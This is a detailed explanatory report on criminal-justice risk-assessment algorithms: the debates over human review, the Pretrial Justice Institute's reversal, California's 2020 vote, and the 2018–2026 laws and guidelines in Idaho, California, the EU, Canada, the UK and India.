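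Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, rejects the idea that human review makes a tool safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on such review and argued, in part, that people do it badly, as laboratory experiments with risk assessments suggest.

The argument's second step is that a requirement people cannot meet does harm, because it makes a flawed tool look acceptable. The agency can say that a person made the decision, the vendor can say that the tool only gave advice, and neither has to show that the tool works. *Loomis* fits this description fairly well. The Wisconsin justices allowed judges to use a formula that nobody in court could examine, partly because they would weigh its score against other information.

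Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of review works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the tool.

The main objection to removing human review is that it would lose the useful information some reviewers add, as the better bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have done.

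But most judges in that city did worse than the tool, so a legislature that requires review cannot assume it will get judges who do better than the tool. The mixed results support the second half of Green's proposal, to test whether review helps in a particular court before relying on it.

The task force wants agencies to record every override with a reason and to publish how often overrides happen. That would provide some of the evidence, but recording reasons only for overrides makes agreement the easier choice, because an official who follows a bad score doesn't have to explain why. A court could avoid this by having judges write down a provisional decision before they see the score, which would also show how often the score changed their decisions.

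### The case for ending use

The Pretrial Justice Institute had spent years encouraging counties to adopt risk tools, but it reversed its position on 7 February 2020. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) stated that the tools "can no longer be a part of our solution", whatever their science, brand or age. The institute had always opposed using scores to decide who stays in jail, and it now also opposed using them to impose conditions such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring.

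One of the institute's reasons was the experience of places that had followed its advice. Some released many more people, but many did not, and racial disparities persisted in both groups. The institute concluded that some places had succeeded because officials wanted to jail fewer people and helped defendants with practical problems such as transport. Counties willing to do that may not need a score, and adopting one will not make other counties do the same.

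The other main reason was racial bias in policing, which affects both the inputs to a score and the arrests it predicts. Publishing the weights would not remove that bias, and a tool could still appear to work well in a validation study that counts arrests. HRDAG cites a 2018 survey in which more than 80% of public defenders thought the tools made racial disparities worse.

In November 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute added a statistical argument in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. The law allows courts to detain people mainly to stop them from fleeing or hurting someone, but most tools predict any missed court date or any new arrest. Only about 3% of people released on felony charges miss court and are still missing a year later. Most of the others who miss a date have not fled, and may have lacked childcare or transportation.

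Violence is hard to predict because it is rare. In Washington, DC, about 1% of people released before trial are arrested for a violent crime. Suppose a court there releases 10,000 people, 100 of whom will have such an arrest, and a tool flags 1,000 people, including 50 of the 100. The other 950 people flagged, or 95%, will not be arrested for a violent crime. Even if a much better tool included 80 of the 100 among its 1,000 flags, 92% of those flags would be wrong. The institute reports that the PSA's violence flag is also wrong more than nine times in ten.

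This is a serious objection to detaining someone because of a score. The 2018 signatories would allow detention only after a prompt hearing at which prosecutors present clear and convincing evidence that the defendant is likely to flee or endanger a particular person. A 5% chance of a violent arrest is far below that standard. Yet 73% of counties with a pretrial tool told the institute in 2019 that they used it to decide whether to release or detain people.

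### California's vote in 2020

California's legislature passed a law in 2018 to replace cash bail with risk assessment. According to LAist's *Prop 25 Fails*, low-risk people would have gone home, and high-risk people would have stayed in jail with a chance to argue for release before a judge. Local court rules would have determined what happened to people in between.

Bail companies, which would have lost their business, forced a referendum that put the law on hold. In November 2020, 56% of voters rejected the law, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). The ACLU of Southern California and the California NAACP also opposed it, although both wanted to end cash bail. Human Rights Watch (2020) opposed it too, objecting to the risk assessments and to giving judges nearly unlimited power to detain people before trial.

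JURIST's *California rejects proposition to end cash bail* (2020) reports that the bail industry spent $10 million, while the law's supporters raised $13.6 million. Bob Hertzberg, the state senator who wrote the law, still blamed the industry's money for the defeat, but the industry had a larger effect by getting the question onto the ballot.

The result is weak evidence of what Californians thought of risk scores, because someone could vote no to keep cash bail, to stop the scores or to limit detention. Cash bail survived, and counties could go on using the tools they already had. The Pretrial Justice Institute counted 18 counties that used a tool built in Virginia and 17 that used one built in Ohio.

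### What supporters of the tools reply

Supporters say critics should compare the tools with what courts would do without them, rather than with an ideal system. A judge without a score still has to predict what a defendant will do. In New York, at least a fifth of the busiest judges made systematic mistakes in those predictions, and strict and lenient judges treated similar people differently.

Under money bail, a low-risk person without savings can stay in jail while a riskier one pays and leaves. The Intercept reported the case of Demontez Campbell, a fast food worker in Kentucky whom the state's tool rated moderate risk. A judge set his bail at $15,000, which he could not pay. After six months in jail he pleaded guilty and got probation. Kentucky's 2011 law had recommended release without money bail for people at moderate risk, so the judge's decision to require money seems at least as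 much to blame as the risk assessment, which the article faults.

Professional bodies and researchers defended the tools soon after the institute's reversal. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies restated its support the same month, citing two decades of research and the experience of Washington, DC, Kentucky and New Jersey (NAPSA, 2020). A group of criminologists and law professors argued in an open letter that the tools could support other reforms, as UVA Today reported. Three of them, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2022), developed the reply in a journal article, *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They answer the charges that the tools are inaccurate, are racially biased and increase detention, and argue that the tools can benefit both people of colour and white people, provided that officials use the results.

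That is a big condition, because judges in Kentucky and Virginia often ignored their tools. The association's examples are also weaker than they look, because Kentucky's early gains faded and nobody could separate the PSA's effect from that of New Jersey's other reforms. Both sides cite Washington, DC, which releases 88% of defendants. The institute cites the city's results as evidence that violence is rare, while the association credits them to the city's use of a risk tool.

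NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments* (2024) reports that most studies did not find racial bias in the tools. That finding depends on how each study defined bias, since the same COMPAS scores looked fair by Northpointe's measure and unfair by ProPublica's.

The comparison with money bail is a good argument against scrapping the scores and changing nothing else. It doesn't address the 2018 signatories' proposal, which would also end money bail, release most people automatically and hold full hearings for the rest. Judges at those hearings would still have to predict what defendants might do, but for far fewer people and with evidence from both sides. No trial has compared that system with one that uses scores, so the choice between them depends partly on whether a county would pay for the hearings.

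### Applying the 2026 framework to a pretrial tool

The most detailed current guidance in the United States comes from the Council on Criminal Justice's task force, chaired by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas. Its members include a deputy police chief, researchers, civil rights advocates and people who have been in prison. Microsoft is among its funders. The task force published its framework in March 2026. Its *Critical Case Studies* (2026), published in September, apply the framework to hypothetical uses of AI for writing police reports, helping public defenders and classifying prisoners.

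None of the three is about a pretrial tool. Prisoner classification is the closest, because it also scores people for future behaviour, but the framework can still be applied to a county considering the PSA. These are the likely answers at the classification stage.

| Question | Likely answer for the PSA |
|---|---|
| Does it decide who goes to jail without substantial human review? | No, if a judge has time to consider each case |
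| Does it weaken the right to contest a decision? | No, if the defence gets the score and the inputs |
| How complex is it? | Simple, because anyone can trace the points |
| How great is the risk? | Substantial, as for any tool that influences pretrial release |
| How great is the opportunity? | Depends on the county's aim |

A yes to either of the first two questions would rule the tool out unless the county could fix the problem. The next step depends on the last answer. A tool with substantial risk and substantial opportunity can go ahead with every safeguard in the framework, while one with substantial risk and low opportunity falls into the "generally avoid" category.

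To count as a substantial opportunity, a tool should have evidence from pilots or independent research that it improves on current practice. The Utah trial provides that evidence for a county that has strict judges and wants fewer people to need cash bail. Neither the Utah trial nor the Dane County trial provides it for a county that wants less crime, and that county should probably not go ahead with the tool.

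The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026, full version with appendices) lists terms the county could put in its contract if it goes ahead, such as independent validation, audit rights for outside experts and the right to refuse updates that change the risk. These terms are meant for a contract with a vendor, but the PSA is a published formula, so the county would have to negotiate them with whoever builds its local software.

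The county would then run a pilot of at least six months. If 2,000 people appeared before its judges in that time and the judges saw the score for a random half of them, the pilot would probably detect an increase in releases without bail like Utah's, from 18% to 24%. It would be much less useful for measuring the score's effect on crime. If about 20% of people were arrested again, the estimated effect on new arrests would have a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points either way, and many of the arrests would come after the pilot had ended. The county would need years of data to learn whether the score had made the public any safer.

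After that, the county would reassess the tool every year. The framework is voluntary, and the task force tells users to adapt it to their own capacity. The task force does not explain how a small agency would find the independent experts it needs. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) proposes federal, state and local institutions to put the task force's standards into practice. Ontario's law commission wants legislation and a dedicated supervisory body.

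### What each mechanism could catch

| Mechanism | Failure it could catch | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A wrong input or an unjustified weight | Mixed: public data exposed ProPublica's sampling mistake, but a published formula did not expose the Dutch software error |
| Local validation | Poor prediction in a new place, for one group or after conditions change | Good for finding faults, as in Pennington County; little on whether courts then act |
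| Independent audit | Coding errors, altered questions and use that departs from the rules | Good where auditors had full access: the Dutch service stopped using OxRec |
| Impact assessment | A tool that addresses the wrong problem, or an old tool put to a new use | Almost none |
| Human review | A score that misses something important about one person | Mixed: a few bail judges improved on their tool, but most did worse |

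## Laws and court rules on predictive tools, 2018 to 2026

Legislators have enacted some of these proposals, mainly those on disclosure and validation. In 2019 Idaho opened its pretrial tools to public inspection, and California required agencies to validate theirs. The European Union has banned one kind of crime prediction and set detailed duties for others, but in July 2026 it postponed those duties until December 2027. Most of these rules apply to whoever builds a tool or calculates its scores, and few restrict what a judge may do with a score.

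### Idaho

The Idaho Legislature's *H0118* (2019) was much stricter as introduced. It would have barred any pretrial risk algorithm until officials had validated it and shown it to be free of bias against every group that discrimination law protects. The COMPAS dispute had shown that hardly any tool could pass on every definition of bias. The Idaho House of Representatives' *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* replaced this text with transparency requirements.

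Idaho's law took effect on 1 July 2019. According to the text published by FindLaw, the public can inspect, audit and test everything the builder used to build or validate a pretrial tool, as well as the written policies on its use. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) adds that defendants can review all the calculations and data behind their own scores, and that the law rules out a trade secrecy defence. The New York prisoners in *Flores* had to sue to get comparable material.

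The statute covers only pretrial tools, so it would not have helped Eric Loomis, whose score came up at sentencing. It also works only if a defendant, journalist or researcher asks for the records, and it doesn't require anyone to test a tool.

In November 2024, the Idaho Supreme Court issued *In re* (2024), an order that allows the state's courts to consider only pretrial tools it has approved, starting on 1 January 2025. The court approved two, the PSA and the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument. Courts may continue to consider them only if the tools are validated locally within five years and every five years after that. The order binds judges more directly than the warnings Wisconsin requires after *Loomis*, because a judge who has read a warning can still use the score.

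The order does not set a minimum accuracy, name who should do the testing or require results by race. It is therefore unclear whether a study with results as poor as Pennington County's would count as a successful validation. Bannock County, which planned to start using the PSA in 2023, set out to record its first 18 months of data for a validation. The deadline is the start of 2030, so an Idaho county that had published nothing by December 2026 had not broken the order.

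### California

The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) requires agencies that run pretrial tools, including county probation departments, to publish each tool's items, scoring and weights, along with any validation studies. An agency must also validate its tool at least every three years, using its own most recent data or, if it has none, data from a similar place in California. A test on another county's defendants can't show whether the tool works locally, though the fallback is understandable for a small county.

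The first validations were originally due by 1 January 2021, but the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* gives the deadline as 1 July 2021. The council, which makes policy for the state's courts, must publish a yearly report on release decisions and possible bias, with release rates broken down by sex, race or ethnicity, and ZIP code. It must also keep a list of the agencies that have met the requirements, according to Siskiyou County's *SB36 Pretrial Compliance*.

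Being left off that list seems to be the main penalty. The duties do not apply to judges, so a judge can keep using a score after its agency misses a deadline. In Idaho, by contrast, the courts would have to stop. The 2020 referendum did not affect SB 36, which regulates the tools counties choose to use and does not require them to use any.

Some evidence suggests that agencies are complying. The Judicial Council of California (2024) published a report on 2023 that lists the tools used in 17 counties, and a report on 2024 has followed. The 17 counties used the PSA or versions of the Ohio and Virginia tools, and COMPAS is not on the list. Yolo County has published an account of how the Ohio tool transfers between jurisdictions, which also suggests that agencies are disclosing some information.

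Evidence that the results change anything is harder to find. SB 36 also called for advice from the council on how to reduce bias. The Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) made four general recommendations and left each county in a pilot programme to work out its own strategy, since no two faced the same problems. That may be sensible, but it lets a county keep using a tool after a validation has found it less accurate for one group.

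### Federal agencies and federal courts

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies use AI. It treats a use as high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

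The memorandum applies only to the executive branch. Its requirements could apply to PATTERN, which the Bureau of Prisons runs, on top of the annual review that the First Step Act requires. It does not cover the risk scores that federal pretrial and probation officers calculate for judges, because those officers work for the judiciary. It also does not cover state courts.

### How the EU would classify a sentencing score

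The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and labels others high-risk, meaning they are legal but come with duties. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which work through many examples. The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

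Suppose a criminal court wants software that estimates how likely a convicted burglar is to reoffend, based on his age, record and work history. The judge would see the estimate before sentencing him.

| Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Probably, but a simple points table is arguable |
| Does the ban on predicting crime apply? | No, because the conviction already links him to a crime |
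| Is the use on the high-risk list? | Yes, as an assessment of the risk of reoffending |
| Can the developer claim an exemption? | No, because the software profiles a person |
| Does it matter that a judge makes the decision? | No |

The first answer is the least certain, because the Act may not cover simple formulas. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. Most deployed instruments are simple formulas, so a court could argue that its software only carries out fixed rules. The Commission's example of a court tool, an "AI-based risk assessment system", doesn't settle the question because it assumes the tool is AI. If simple tools fall outside the Act, a court could avoid the Act's duties by choosing one. That would be strange, because simple tools can also make serious errors. The Dutch probation service misrated people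 for seven years with a short published formula.

The ban covers predictions that a person will commit a crime if they are based *solely* on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone or predict what they will do, which fairly describes risk scoring. The European Commission nevertheless thinks that a score isn't based solely on profiling if verifiable facts, such as a conviction or the facts behind an arrest, already link the person to criminal activity. One of its examples is a score for young suspects the police have just detained.

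On the Commission's reading, the ban hardly affects courts, because nearly everyone they score has at least been arrested. It mainly covers software that picks out people whom nobody yet suspects. This reading seems more plausible than a broader one, because a ban that included forecasts about convicted people would cover almost every tool that courts and prisons use and leave little for the high-risk category on reoffending to regulate. The argument for the broader reading is that a burglary conviction proves only the past burglary, while the forecast of the next one may still come entirely from a profile.

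The draft is less clear about tools that use only a criminal record. One paragraph leaves them out of the high-risk category and the ban doesn't mention them, so they might seem to fall under neither rule. This is probably a drafting problem, since a later example treats a prison's reoffending tool as high-risk even though it may rely on the prisoner's record.

The high-risk category on reoffending covers use by law enforcement authorities, but the Commission counts criminal courts as both judicial and law enforcement authorities. The Act lets developers exempt software that performs a minor task, such as checking a probation officer's risk form for missing answers or mismatched dates, unless the software profiles people. Having a judge review the score doesn't change the software's classification, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk software.

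A separate high-risk category covers AI that helps a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It includes software that finds similar cases and drafts suggestions from their outcomes, but not a keyword search of past judgments. The category excludes tools that lawyers use for their clients, so a product that forecasts court rulings could be unregulated when a lawyer uses it but high-risk when a court uses it to help decide a case.

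### The duties that come with the high-risk label

Several of the Act's duties address failures that audits have found in existing tools:

- Training data must be relevant and representative enough, and must take account of the place where people will use the system. It would have been hard to defend OxRec's old Swedish data under this rule.
- The system must keep automatic logs, and whoever uses it must store them for at least six months. Logs kept only that long would cover a small part of an error like the Dutch one.
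- The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to defer to it, and override it.
- A public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses the system.
- A person whom a decision harms can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The right to an explanation is weaker than Idaho's right to review the calculations, because someone like Glenn Rodriguez might receive an explanation of the software's role without learning how much one disputed answer had raised his score.

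The public will also see less information about these tools than in Idaho or California. Developers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but systems in the law enforcement category go in a section closed to the public.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and moved the date for uses on the high-risk list to 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay includes law enforcement. The official reason is that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were behind schedule, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

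Public authorities may have longer to bring older tools into compliance. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave them until August 2030 for systems already in use. This would include Catalonia's RisCanvi if it counts as AI.

The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Omnibus did not change it. The right to an explanation formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those do not apply until December 2027, so a defendant probably can't use it before then.

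One of the other amendments could make audits easier. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union has now extended that permission to organisations that use the systems. A probation service could therefore test its own tool for bias, though the amendment doesn't require it to. The Dutch service never checked OxRec for discrimination. Another amendment weakens the duty to train staff. Organisations must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

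National authorities will enforce the Act, but they may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a prison service that built its own score could face no fine even where a company selling one could be fined heavily. Nobody has had to comply with the high-risk duties yet, so there is no record of compliance.

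### The Council of Europe, Canada and the United Kingdom

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, took up the subject before the EU did. In December 2018 its commission on the efficiency of justice adopted a non-binding ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. The charter sorts uses of AI by how cautious courts should be. It encourages better case-law search, calls for more research before anyone profiles judges or predicts rulings, and advises the "most extreme reservations" about profiling individuals in criminal cases.

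The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, binds the countries that ratify it. They must assess risks to human rights and provide remedies, but can choose their methods. The treaty can take effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement and names regression as an example, so it avoids the EU's problem of definition. A department must publish an impact assessment that places the system at one of four levels. The higher levels require outside review and a final decision by a person. The directive does not bind courts, and it covers only systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, which excludes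 the older tools that Jeffrey Ewert challenged. The prison service's duty regarding those tools still comes from the statute in his case.

Since February 2024, UK government policy, though not statute, has required departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The record describes how the tool works, what data it uses and what part people play. The requirement seems to be meant for tools like the predictors in OASys. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the government had published only 33 records by that January.

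Courts in several countries have also issued separate guidance on judges' own use of chatbots for research and drafting.

### India's draft ban

The strictest proposal is the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft published on 3 June. It would forbid courts to use AI for risk scoring for any purpose, including assessing the risk of flight or reoffending, eligibility for bail and the credibility of witnesses. A broader clause would forbid using AI to predict the future behaviour of anyone involved in a case. No authority could relax either prohibition.

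Elsewhere, the draft tells courts to presume in favour of adopting AI and approves its use for translation, transcription, legal research and scheduling. The drafters therefore seem to object to predictions about people in particular, not to software in courts generally.

They would also forbid courts from using AI to predict the outcome of disputes. This clause is not on the list of absolute prohibitions, so it has no guarantee against being relaxed. France took almost the opposite approach. It allowed predictions of how a court will rule but made it a crime to profile individual judges.

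The ban has two likely gaps. It applies to "court processes", so a prison department could presumably still score prisoners for its own decisions. It also covers only AI systems, which the draft defines as systems that infer and learn from data. It would probably not cover a points table that an official filled in by hand, even though the defendant would get the same kind of score.

Under the draft, officials would report any violation to a committee of judges, which could suspend the system after an inquiry. The draft sets no start date. The Chief Justice of India would choose one for the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each High Court would choose one for the courts below it, so the ban could begin at different times in different states. The Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) extended the original 20 June deadline for public responses.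 In November 2026 the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft.
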